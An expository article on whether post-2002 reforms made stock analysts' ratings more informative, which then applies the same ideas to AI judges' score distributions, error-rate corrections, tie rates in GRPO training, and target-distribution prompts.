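After 2002, analysts' ratings matched their own forecasts more closely, and banking business influenced the ratings less. But most researchers who studied investors' reactions found that ratings were no more informative than before, or were less informative. Both results can be true because researchers have measured informativeness in several ways, which don't always give the same result.

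### Three measures of informativeness

Researchers most often measure how informative a rating is by the stock's price reaction. If a rating gives investors new information, the price should move when the rating comes out. Researchers usually take the stock's return over about three days and subtract the return of similar stocks. In Madureira's data for 1995 to 2003, stocks gained more than 2% on average around an upgrade and lost more than 3% around a downgrade, relative to their industries.

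Some of that movement may be a response to news rather than to the rating. Leaving out ratings issued around earnings announcements made almost no difference to Madureira's results, but other news could still affect them. A press release from Tulane University (2009) describes a study by Altınkılıç and Hansen in which a rating change moved the price by only 0.03% on average. If that estimate is right, most of the price movement usually seen around a rating change has little to do with the rating.

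Investors can overreact to a rating, so it is useful to check the price reaction against later returns, which show whether the rating turned out to be right. Ratings from the ten firms in the Global Settlement moved prices more on the day they were issued than other brokers' ratings did, but Madureira found that six months later, the stocks those firms had rated had usually done no better or worse than stocks with the same ratings from other brokers. But a stock's return over six months depends on many things besides what the analyst knew, so it takes a lot of ratings to detect a difference.

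Researchers also have to choose whether to test the rating itself or the change in it. *Ratings Changes, Ratings Levels, and the Predictive Value of Analysts' Recommendations* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2010) found that both predict returns. Among stocks with the same kind of rating change, buys did better than holds and sells, and among stocks with the same rating, recently upgraded ones did best.

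A third measure compares the rating with the analyst's own estimate of what the stock is worth. Analysts rarely publish such an estimate in full, but they do publish earnings forecasts, and researchers can work out a value from those. One method, the residual income model, starts with the company's book value (its assets minus its debts) and adds the value today of any profits beyond what investors require. Suppose the book value is $50 a share, investors require 10% a year, and the analyst expects earnings of $8 a share every year, all paid out to shareholders. The company then earns $3 a year more than the required $5, so the value per share is

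V = 50 + (8 − 5) / 0.10 = 80.

If an analyst's forecasts imply that a stock is worth $80 (V) and its price (P) is $64, V/P is 1.25, which means the stock is undervalued according to those forecasts. An analyst who still rates it a sell must be relying on something other than the forecasts. Comparing ratings with V/P shows whether they are consistent with the forecasts, but the ratings and forecasts can both be wrong even when they agree.

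### Stronger buys, weaker sells and less information overall

The best-known study of the price reaction, *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), compared ratings from before and after September 2002. The first period began in November 2000 and the second ended in December 2004, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The study is by Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, some of whom later compared brokers' benchmarks.

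Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative. Neutral and unfavourable ratings became more common and less informative. Taking all ratings together, informativeness fell.

An example shows how all of this can happen at once. Suppose an analyst covers ten stocks and correctly ranks them by how they will perform over the next year. The best will beat the market by 4.5 percentage points, the second best by 3.5, and so on down to the worst, which will lag it by 4.5. Under the old scale, the top three are strong buys, the next three buys, the next three holds and the last one a sell. Under a new three-tier scale, the top four are buys, the next four holds and the last two sells.

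| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings | 6 stocks, average +2.0 | 4 stocks, average +3.0 |
| Holds | 3 stocks, average −2.5 | 4 stocks, average −1.0 |
| Sells | 1 stock, −4.5 | 2 stocks, average −4.0 |
| Investor's average error | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

The last row assumes an investor who predicts each stock's return from the average for its label, with separate averages for strong buys (+3.5) and buys (+0.5). A favourable rating now points to a bigger gain than before, and holds and sells point to smaller losses. But the investor's average error is 50% larger, because the analyst now sorts the stocks into three groups instead of four.

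That loss came from removing a tier, not from the more balanced distribution. If the analyst had merged strong buys with buys and changed nothing else, the average error would have been 1.1 points. Moving stocks down the scale reduced it to 0.9, which didn't fully offset the effect of the merger.

Real ratings changed in a similar way. Madureira found that prices reacted less to unfavourable ratings after the rules, as you'd expect if analysts no longer saved those ratings for the worst stocks. Reactions to the new buys were not clearly different from reactions to the old strong buys. The move to three tiers is therefore a plausible reason for the overall decline.

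Another possible reason is that some of the best analysts left. According to the Rotman School of Management, the share of star analysts leaving investment banks rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards, while departures from other firms did not change. The stock market was also calmer by 2004 than in 2001, and when prices swing less in general, they may move less in response to ratings.

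Regulation Fair Disclosure, an SEC rule from October 2000, is a less likely cause. It stopped companies from giving analysts important information before other investors, which could well have made ratings less informative. But both periods Kadan and colleagues compared came after it took effect, so it could explain the decline only if its effects built up slowly.

Other studies mostly agree that ratings did not become more informative to investors. GAO reviewed four studies, and three of them, including the one by Kadan and colleagues, found that investors learned about as much from rating changes after the reforms as before, or less. The fourth, by Michael Cliff, found stronger price reactions to both buys and sells.

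Madureira's earlier paper found no decline in how well the settlement firms' ratings predicted six-month returns. It followed returns only to the end of 2003, so it covers little more than the first year after the rules.

Loh and Stulz (2009), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, even found an improvement, but they measured how often rating changes moved a stock's price noticeably, rather than the average reaction. Only about 10% of changes did so, and such changes were more likely after Regulation Fair Disclosure and the Global Settlement. They can become more common while the average reaction falls. If ten rating changes each move a price by 2%, and later one moves it by 8% and nine by 1%, the average drops from 2% to 1.7%, but one change now has a noticeable effect.

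### Closer to the analysts' own forecasts

The evidence on consistency is more favourable to the rules. Chen and Chen (2009), in *NASD Rule 2711 and Changes in Analysts' Independence in Making Stock Recommendations*, compared ratings with values estimated from analysts' earnings forecasts between 1994 and 2005. They used more than 400,000 observations, each covering one company in one month, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010).

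Chen and Chen found no significant link between the ratings and the value estimates before the rule. After the rule, stocks that looked cheap based on the analysts' own forecasts tended to get better ratings. This change was greatest for stocks whose analysts had the strongest potential conflicts of interest.

Chen and Chen measured those conflicts by how much banking business the analyst's employer did and how much outside money the rated company was raising. Both measures were still linked to better ratings after the rule, but the links were 30% to 45% weaker.

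These results don't contradict those of Kadan and colleagues, because analysts publish their forecasts. If an analyst rated every stock with a V/P above 1.1 a buy and every stock below 0.9 a sell, the ratings would be perfectly consistent with the forecasts. But an investor who had already read the forecasts could predict every rating and would learn nothing from it, so the price wouldn't move. Another analyst might rate a stock a buy on a hunch that the forecasts don't reflect. That rating would be less consistent with the forecasts but could give investors more new information.

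A rating that matches the analyst's forecasts is still useful to investors who read only the rating. Most small investors probably do, since few are likely to build a residual income model from the forecasts.

Ratings were still poor predictions, even though they matched the forecasts more closely. In *Do Analysts Practice What They Preach and Should Investors Listen?*, Barniv, Hope and colleagues (2008) also found that ratings moved closer to residual income values, mainly after the 2002 and 2003 reforms and not after Regulation Fair Disclosure. But in their data for 1993 to 2005, stocks with better ratings tended to have lower returns over the following year. The reforms weakened this link without removing it.

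Values calculated from the same analysts' forecasts did predict returns in the right direction. Barniv and colleagues concluded that analysts still had motives for their ratings other than picking underpriced stocks. But Barber, Lehavy and Trueman found that better-rated stocks earned higher returns, so researchers evidently disagree about whether higher ratings predicted lower returns. The answer may depend on the sample and on how long researchers follow the returns.

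Other measures of quality also gave mixed results. GAO reviewed three studies on whether investors could make more money from ratings after the reforms, and only one suggested that they could. Another study found that investment bank analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate compared with those of other analysts. Officials at one institutional money manager told GAO that research had become more independent, but not necessarily better.

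### What a broker's share of buys could tell investors

The rules also required brokers to publish how often they gave each rating, which gave investors a new way to interpret it. A rating can carry up to −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the share of the broker's stocks that receive it. The limit is 1.74 bits for a buy from a broker that rates 30% of its stocks a buy, and 0.32 bits for a buy from one that rates 80% a buy. In theory, an investor should give more weight to a buy from the first broker and to a downgrade from the second.

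Returns fit this theory. Barber and colleagues compared brokers with high and low shares of buy ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. Stocks upgraded to buy by the brokers with the lowest shares beat those upgraded by the brokers with the highest by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month, or about 6 percentage points a year.

Downgrades showed the opposite pattern. Stocks lowered to hold or sell by brokers that rated most stocks a buy did worse than those lowered by brokers with fewer buy ratings, by an average of 46 basis points a month. According to the University of Michigan release, investors might do best to have two brokers, one pessimistic and one optimistic.

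Brokers with many buy ratings in one period tended to have many in the next, so an investor could have used a broker's distribution from the previous quarter to judge its current ratings. Profiting from this would have been harder. LeCompte, summarizing the study, notes that the strategy involved trading so many stocks that the costs might have wiped out the profit, and that small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the gaps.

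Brokers issued nearly all of these ratings before they had to publish their rating distributions. Anyone who wanted to use the pattern in the 1990s had to collect and count thousands of ratings.

### Did investors learn to use the distributions?

Both gaps shrank after 2002, according to LeCompte. We would expect this if investors had started using the published percentages. They would buy more eagerly when a broker with few buy ratings upgraded a stock, so the price would rise at once, leaving less to gain in the following months.

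But the evidence for learning is weak, because the study ended in June 2003, less than ten months after the first distributions appeared. Suppose the gap between the two groups of brokers varied from month to month with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (an invented figure). Over the study's 90 months, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.21 points, so a gap of 0.50 points would be hard to attribute to chance. Over ten months, the standard error would be about 0.63 points, and a true gap of 0.50 points could easily go undetected.

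The mass relabelling of 2002, which barely moved prices, could also have reduced the gaps. If the study counted the new sells as downgrades, downgrades by brokers that had issued many buys would have looked less informative, even if no investor had read the disclosed percentages.

Price reactions are a better test of whether investors use the published distribution of ratings. If they do, they should react more strongly to a downgrade from a broker that rarely issues one. In *Distribution of stock ratings and analyst recommendation revision*, Chan, Lo and Su (2014) found that the market tended to heed downgrades by analysts with a high percentage of buy ratings. This suggests that investors considered how rare a downgrade was, though they may have known an analyst's habits from experience rather than from the published figures.

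Chan and colleagues also found that a high share of buys made an analyst more likely to downgrade stocks or stop covering them. The downgrades were usually to hold, not to an unfavourable rating. Dropped stocks disappear from the distribution, so ending coverage is another way for a broker to have few sells.

The most direct study of the published percentages is *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (Chen and Chen, 2013), which covers 50 large brokers from 2003 to 2011. It found that the share of buy ratings rose over the period, while the share of those buy ratings that went to banking clients fell.

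Brokers with a higher share of buy ratings had more accurate earnings forecasts, and their buy ratings on newly covered stocks were more profitable for investors. Chen and Chen concluded that these brokers had many buys largely because they chose better companies to cover. A high share of buys is therefore not necessarily a sign of inflated ratings.

Suppose two brokers have identical opinions about 100 stocks and expect 50 to beat the market. One rates all 100, so 50% of its ratings are buys. The other drops the 40 stocks it likes least and rates the remaining 60, so 83% of its ratings are buys. Both brokers' buy lists contain the same 50 stocks, so a buy means the same thing from either of them.

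A buy from the second broker carries as much information as one from the first, 1 bit, if we count the broker's decision to cover the stock. The broker covers only 60 of the 100 stocks, so that decision carries 0.74 bits. The rating itself adds at most 0.26 bits, which makes the broker's distribution look much less informative. Investors can account for the coverage decision only if they know which stocks the broker left out, and the rules don't require brokers to publish that.

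Even analysts who select stocks carefully can be overoptimistic. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) point out in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* that analysts who choose stocks they like will tend to pick some they have overestimated. If they don't allow for this, their ratings will be too favourable on average, even without a conflict of interest.

The study of 50 brokers seems to conflict with the study by Barber and colleagues, in which upgrades by brokers with few buy ratings did better. But the two studies cover different years and partly different kinds of ratings. Selective coverage should matter more for first ratings than for upgrades, because a first rating also reflects the broker's choice to cover the stock, while an upgrade is for a stock the broker already covers.

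Brokers whose buy ratings included a larger share of banking clients had less profitable upgrades to buy and less accurate earnings forecasts. Chen and Chen therefore interpreted the client percentage as a better sign of bias than the overall distribution of ratings. An investor who distrusted every broker with many buys would have penalised some for covering good companies, and could have missed a biased broker with an average distribution.

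Chen and Chen also found evidence that investors did not fully understand what the percentages implied. Later returns suggest this too. If investors had used the client percentage correctly, they would have discounted upgrades from the more conflicted brokers immediately, and the percentage would no longer have predicted which upgrades were followed by better returns. Some investors may have used the figures, but too few did, or they used them too poorly, for prices to fully reflect the conflicts.

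### Investors who take ratings literally

How much disclosure can help depends on who reads the ratings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002 and used trade size to tell institutions from individuals. The method is imperfect because an institution can split a large order into small ones, but the two groups behaved very differently.

Small investors took ratings literally. They bought more than usual after a buy rating and did nothing unusual after a hold. Large investors treated ratings as about one level too high. They did not buy more than usual after a buy rating, and they sold after a hold.

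Large investors also considered the analyst's employer, and bought after a strong buy rating only if that firm had not helped the rated company sell securities. Small investors responded just as positively whether or not the firm had this conflict, even though taking conflicted analysts' ratings at face value led to larger losses.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that small investors' behaviour can't be explained entirely by a lack of information about who had a conflict, a problem that disclosure should help with. Even without knowing about a particular analyst's conflicts, small investors could have allowed for analysts' general optimism, since anyone who followed ratings regularly should have noticed that only about 5% were unfavourable. Small investors also paid no special attention to analysts at firms that never sold securities for companies, although those firms were easy to identify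 and their ratings were the least inflated.

Almost all of those trades took place before September 2002, when large investors were already discounting ratings but brokers did not yet have to publish their rating distributions. The trades therefore can't show whether publication changed small investors' behaviour. If small investors ignored an imbalance they could see for themselves, a percentage in the disclosure pages of a research report may not have helped them much.

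The difference seems to have persisted after the rules, since Birru and colleagues found that small investors were also worse than institutions at telling good top picks from bad ones.

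## What could a reader learn from an AI judge's published score distribution?

People might read an AI judge's 8 differently if they knew how often the judge gives one. Publishing the score distribution would not change the judge or its scores, so tied answers would still be tied.

### From a raw score to a percentile

Suppose a judge gives 9 or 10 to 45% of answers, 8 to 35%, and 7 or less to 20% (invented figures). An 8 out of 10 sounds good, but it beats only 20% of the answers and loses to 45%. A percentile puts this in one number by counting half of the ties as lower scores:

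percentile of s = share of scores below s + half the share equal to s.

The 8 is at percentile 20 + 17.5 = 37.5, which is below the middle.

Converting scores to percentiles removes any error that keeps the answers in the same order. Judge A, from the example at the start, adds 2 to every answer's true quality, so its 8 has the same percentile as a 6 from an accurate judge that scored the same answers. Percentiles also correct Judge B's compressed scores. They can't undo pooling, where answers of different quality get the same score. The answers that got an 8 lie anywhere between the 20th and 55th percentiles, and a reader can't learn from the distribution which of them are better. The reader can at least see that this judge's scores are too coarse to compare answers of similar quality.

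A percentile also compares an answer only with the others that the judge scored. An answer at the 37th percentile may be excellent if most of the others are even better. Converting percentiles back to an absolute scale requires human scores. *ActTraitBench* (2026), which compares language models' behaviour with human personality data, replaces each judge score with the average human score around the same percentile. This forces the two distributions to match, so it would hide a real difference between the models and people on a trait.

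Matching is safer when it uses scores that people and the judge gave to the same items. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, did this for four judges on five collections of answers, all scored from 1 to 5. The typical distance between the judge's score and the human one fell from about 0.77 points to 0.53, and exact agreement rose from about 42% to 55%. The typical rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.49, because an order-preserving conversion can't correct the order of wrongly ranked answers.

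Subasic and colleagues also compared many other corrections, and all of them did badly on BiGGen Bench, a collection in which each question has its own scoring guide. A 4 can therefore mean different things on different questions. A single distribution for a judge used for many different tasks would have the same weakness.

Distributions are easier to compare when several judges score the same answers. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) published histograms of the scores, from 1 to 10, that different judges gave the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10. This difference must come from the judges, so a reader can safely conclude that a 10 from the Qwen3 judges is weaker evidence of a good solution than a 10 from the GPT-OSS judges.

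A wide spread of scores does not prove that a judge is accurate. Of the five judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Grok 4.3 had the widest spread and was the least accurate, while GPT-5.4 had the narrowest spread and was the most accurate.

### Good answers or an easy judge?

For a judge that only passes or fails answers, the whole distribution is one number, the pass rate. Suppose 60% of the answers are right. The judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) is 0.96, and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails) is 0.25. Its pass rate is

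0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876.

A perfect judge grading a better batch, with 87.6% right answers, would also pass 87.6%. The two judges would publish identical distributions, although one makes no mistakes and the other passes three quarters of the wrong answers. Similarly, a broker's many buy ratings could mean that it is too optimistic or that it covers only stocks it likes.

A reader who knows the judge's error rates can solve the puzzle. If θ is the true share of right answers and p is the pass rate, then

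p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first judge this is 0.126 / 0.21, or 0.60. For the perfect judge the denominator is 1 and θ equals the pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who derived it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

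The denominator measures how much the judge's verdict depends on whether the answer is right. The first judge would pass 75% of a batch of all wrong answers and 96% of a batch of all right ones. As true accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, the pass rate rises by only 21 points, so every point of error in the pass rate becomes almost five points of error in the accuracy estimate. If the denominator is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and its pass rate can't be used to estimate accuracy.

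Mistakes in estimating a judge's error rates matter just as much. If a check on a small sample put the first judge's specificity at 0.30 instead of 0.25, the formula would return 68% instead of 60%.

Human labels are still needed even when more pass rates are published. Suppose the first judge also grades a second batch, in which 80% of the answers are right, and passes 91.8%. A perfect judge would produce the same two pass rates if 87.6% of the answers in the first batch and 91.8% in the second were right. Someone has to check some of the answers to tell which explanation is correct.

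### Fourteen judges that rarely say no

The error rates in this example are close to measured ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on the five sets that were new for this study.

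Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but failed less than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. The problem is hard to see from accuracy alone because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that passed 96% of the valid comments and failed 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that passed everything.

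The study also tested ways to estimate the share of a model's feedback that is valid. The table gives the largest error in percentage points, except for the regression figures, which are averages over different choices of labelled models.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing badly formatted verdicts | 4.8 |
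| Fail a comment if any four judges fail it, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human-labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled models | 1.2 |

The largest single error came from a judge that was too harsh, not too agreeable. It estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, when the true figure was 92.8%. Missing or unusable verdicts, which made up almost 10% of the total before the repair, also caused much of the majority vote's error.

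Voting can cancel out mistakes that judges make independently, but these judges shared many of theirs. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, and a majority vote caught only 19.2%. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 30.9%. The researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best number.

The regression applies the pass-rate equation to every pairing of a judge with a model. This gives 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: 14 shares of valid feedback, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities. Without human labels, the method was off by 15.8 points because, as with the two batches above, different combinations of good feedback and lenient judges can produce the same pass rates. Adding human labels for one model was enough to match the four-judge veto.

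The 1.2-point error with five labelled models looks better than it is. Only one labelled model was left for testing, so the figure is an average of single errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The six models also performed similarly, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. Without any judge, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halved that error, a real but modest gain. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades.

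### How sure can a reader be?

A corrected pass rate needs a margin of error that covers the human labels as well as the answers tested. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), give a method for this. Write q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity and n for the number of answers the judge grades, and suppose people have labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones to estimate the error rates. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

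[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers, which is cheap, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. The denominator is squared, so dividing by it multiplies the variance by about 23 for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25.

If people labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 60% estimate for that judge would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, even if the judge graded millions of answers. If people instead labelled 200 answers drawn at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points, so using labels to correct a judge this bad wastes them.

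Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and a judge barely above that level helps only when about half the answers are right. They then estimated both rates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the seven met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

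The margins of error were reliable. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did. On Chatbot Arena they contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide would often be unable to show which of two similar models is better.

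When most answers are right, there may be too few labelled wrong answers for the correction to be reliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to four models' film recommendations with only three labelled examples of titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

A reader can use a judge's published sensitivity and specificity to correct its scores on a new batch with a different share of right answers, because the two figures measure its performance on right and wrong answers separately. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where they differed. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's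 right answers from its wrong ones. The correction's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human-labelled average and relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

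The correction also extends to rating scales, where it replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each score to papers of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale with a judge that favoured the middle. The judge put 633 papers in the two middle grades, where 550 belonged, and the corrected estimate was 544. A reader would know roughly how many papers deserve each grade, but not which papers. If the judge scores two grades identically, even the totals can't be recovered, because the equations no longer have a unique solution.

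### The training algorithm as a reader

When developers train a model with a judge's scores, the first reader of those scores is an algorithm. A common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), standardises the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then favours the answers with a positive advantage. In the opening example, Judge A's scores of 4, 6, 8 and 10 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Judge B's scores of 7.4, 7.8, 8.2 and 8.6 become the same four advantages. Subtracting the average removes leniency, and dividing by the standard deviation removes uniform compression, so disclosing either would not improve the training.

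However, pooled answers still get the same advantage. Judge C gave the middle two answers an 8 each, and both get an advantage of zero. If eight answers all score 9, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The usual rule then sets all the advantages to zero, as Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Range-GRPO*, so the model learns nothing from the scores about which answer was best.

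Standardising can also exaggerate small differences. If seven answers score 9 and one scores 8, the answer that scored 8 gets an advantage of −2.65, however trivial the reason for the lost point. The variant Dr.GRPO subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation. This avoids the exaggeration, but compressed scores then produce a weaker training signal.

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would often leave the algorithm without a signal. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right, the judge passes all eight answers in about 35% of groups. A perfect judge would give all eight the same verdict in fewer than 2% of groups.

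Identical rewards are sometimes correct. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which used answers that a program could check, nearly 45% of groups of 16 contained only wrong answers early in training, and about 35% still did at the end. In Yang, Cheng and colleagues' *GRRM* (2026), by contrast, judges gave top marks to translations that differed widely in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked translations correctly 56% of the time when it scored each one alone and 70% when it was given the whole group. That improvement came from changing the judge's task, and disclosure doesn't change the task.

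An overall distribution can hide these ties. A judge that gave every answer to an easy prompt a 9 and every answer to a hard prompt a 5 would have a varied distribution but be useless for this kind of training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both the share of pairs within groups that have equal rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If six of eight answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but the group still provides a training signal.

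A low tie rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate. In one study, fewer pairs tied in all eight settings when ratings from 0 to 10 replaced true-or-false verdicts, but the stronger of the two judges became less accurate in all four of its settings.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure would give a separate score distribution for each task and each version of the judge, including its prompt, because scores can shift when a supplier replaces the model. It would report one distribution for the answers the judge grades in normal use and another for a common reference set labelled by people and scored by other judges. Readers could use the reference set to tell whether high scores come from a lenient judge or good answers, and to see the judge's error rates and tie rate.

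Researchers already recommend parts of this. Fiedler's checklist includes the sensitivity, the specificity and the correction's denominator, each with a confidence interval, and a statement of whether the error rates were measured on the same model that the judge is now grading. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for research papers, whose first item is whether a model judged other models' output or labelled human text.

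The table shows what such a disclosure might look like for the pass/fail judge in the earlier example, with 500 reference answers.

| Item | Imaginary figure |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model version, prompt and date |
| Pass rate in normal use | 91% |
| Pass rate on the reference set | 87.6% |
| Right reference answers passed | 288 of 300 |
| Wrong reference answers failed | 50 of 200 |
| Same verdict for a right and a wrong answer to one prompt | 73% of pairs |

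A reader who saw only the first pass rate would think that 91% of the answers in normal use were right. Correcting for the judge's error rates lowers the estimate to 76%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 87% if the judge has graded many answers. The tie rate shows that the judge is nearly useless for choosing between two answers, since it usually passes both.

A judge's leniency matters to a school with a pass mark, but perhaps less to someone choosing a judge by how well it agrees with human markers. Sunkavalli ranked twelve essay judges by that agreement, before and after removing each judge's average offset. Some pairs swapped places, but chance could explain every swap.

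The reference set should include enough right and wrong answers from every model that readers want to compare. Otherwise the disclosed error rates could mislead readers as badly as they did in the biology comparison, where the correction moved the estimate further from the truth.

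## Does a new scale or a target distribution make AI judges spread their scores?

A new scale or a target distribution can spread out an AI judge's scores, but often doesn't make them more accurate. Judges follow a target distribution well when they have good evidence about each item and know how it compares with others. Changing the number of points on the scale usually has small effects that vary by task. Using the judge's probabilities for each possible score, or having it compare answers side by side, separates tied answers better, though both methods have drawbacks.

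### Telling the judge how many low marks to give

Some firms tell managers what share of their staff should receive each rating, because managers otherwise rate nearly everyone average or better. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They first asked it to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives. One prompt used a generic scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). The other defined each mark as a fifth of the group, so a 1 meant the executive was among the worst 20%.

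GPT-5-mini gave about 60% of the executives a 3 on the generic scale. The quintile scale spread the ratings slightly more, but mostly upwards. On that scale, one of the 501 executives (0.2%) got a 1, and 3.4% got a 2. Ratings on a quintile scale should average 3, but the average rose from 3.41 on the generic scale to 3.57. When GPT-5-mini rated five executives at once, the spread widened again, but only 0.8% got a 1 and the average rose to 3.68.

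These prompts named the executives and their companies but contained no performance data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. A cautious rater with so little evidence would rarely give a 1 or a 5, because it could seldom be confident that someone belonged in the bottom or top fifth. Its ratings would average about 3, so caution can explain the narrow spread but not the leniency.

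In the second test, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, with each application written at a randomly chosen quality level from 1 to 5. A separate instance of the model, which was not given these levels, then rated the applications. When it rated one application at a time on the generic scale, it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five applications per prompt on the quintile scale, it gave each mark to about 20% of applications, as instructed.

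The table shows the average distance between the rating and the assigned level, calculated from their regressions.

| Scale | One at a time | Three at once | Five at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Quintile | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Rating five applications together improved accuracy, while the target distribution made almost no difference. With five at once, the quintile scale produced a nearly perfect distribution, but its ratings were no closer to the assigned levels than those on the generic scale. The errors might be larger with real applications, because here the same model wrote and rated the texts and may have used the same criteria for a bad application in both tasks.

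The third test used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed the text in 100 distorted images, ten to a page. A rater saw how many images a worker got right on one random page, along with the average (42.5%) and standard deviation (15.5 points) for all workers. One page is noisy evidence, partly because some pages had tighter time limits. With the quintile scale, GPT-5-mini's ratings showed neither leniency nor bunching in the middle, even though it rated each worker separately. With the generic scale, it still gave 56.5% of workers a 3.

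Rilke and Sliwka also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate each worker's overall percentage. Its ratings followed this line almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage on the page).

This equals 42.5 + 0.525 × (percentage − 42.5), the Bayesian formula for a cautious rater with a weight w of 0.525. A worker who got 90% on the page received a rating of about 67, because such a good page probably involved some luck. The ratings were less spread out than the page results and were close to the best possible estimates.

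Human raters in the original experiment had the same information but were 9.7 points more generous when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change when its prompt mentioned the bonus. After allowing for the noise in the page results, its ratings were 8.9 points closer to the truth than the human ratings when there was no bonus, and 12.6 points closer when there was one.

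To place an item in the worst 20%, a judge needs evidence about that item and some idea of what the others are like. GPT-5-mini's prompt contained no evidence about the executives, and listing five names together didn't add any. For the applications, the model had the full text of each, and seeing five at once let it compare them. For the workers, it had a test result and the average for everyone, so it could rate them one at a time. The scale also needs a clear definition, since even good data doesn't define "meets expectations". The three tests differed in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

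### More points or fewer

Developers can also change the scale without setting a target. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average AI score with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one group is more lenient.

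Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). The differences are small, and the order varied by task. On answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the 0 to 10 scale had the highest agreement. With only 25 items per task, chance could easily account for some of the variation.

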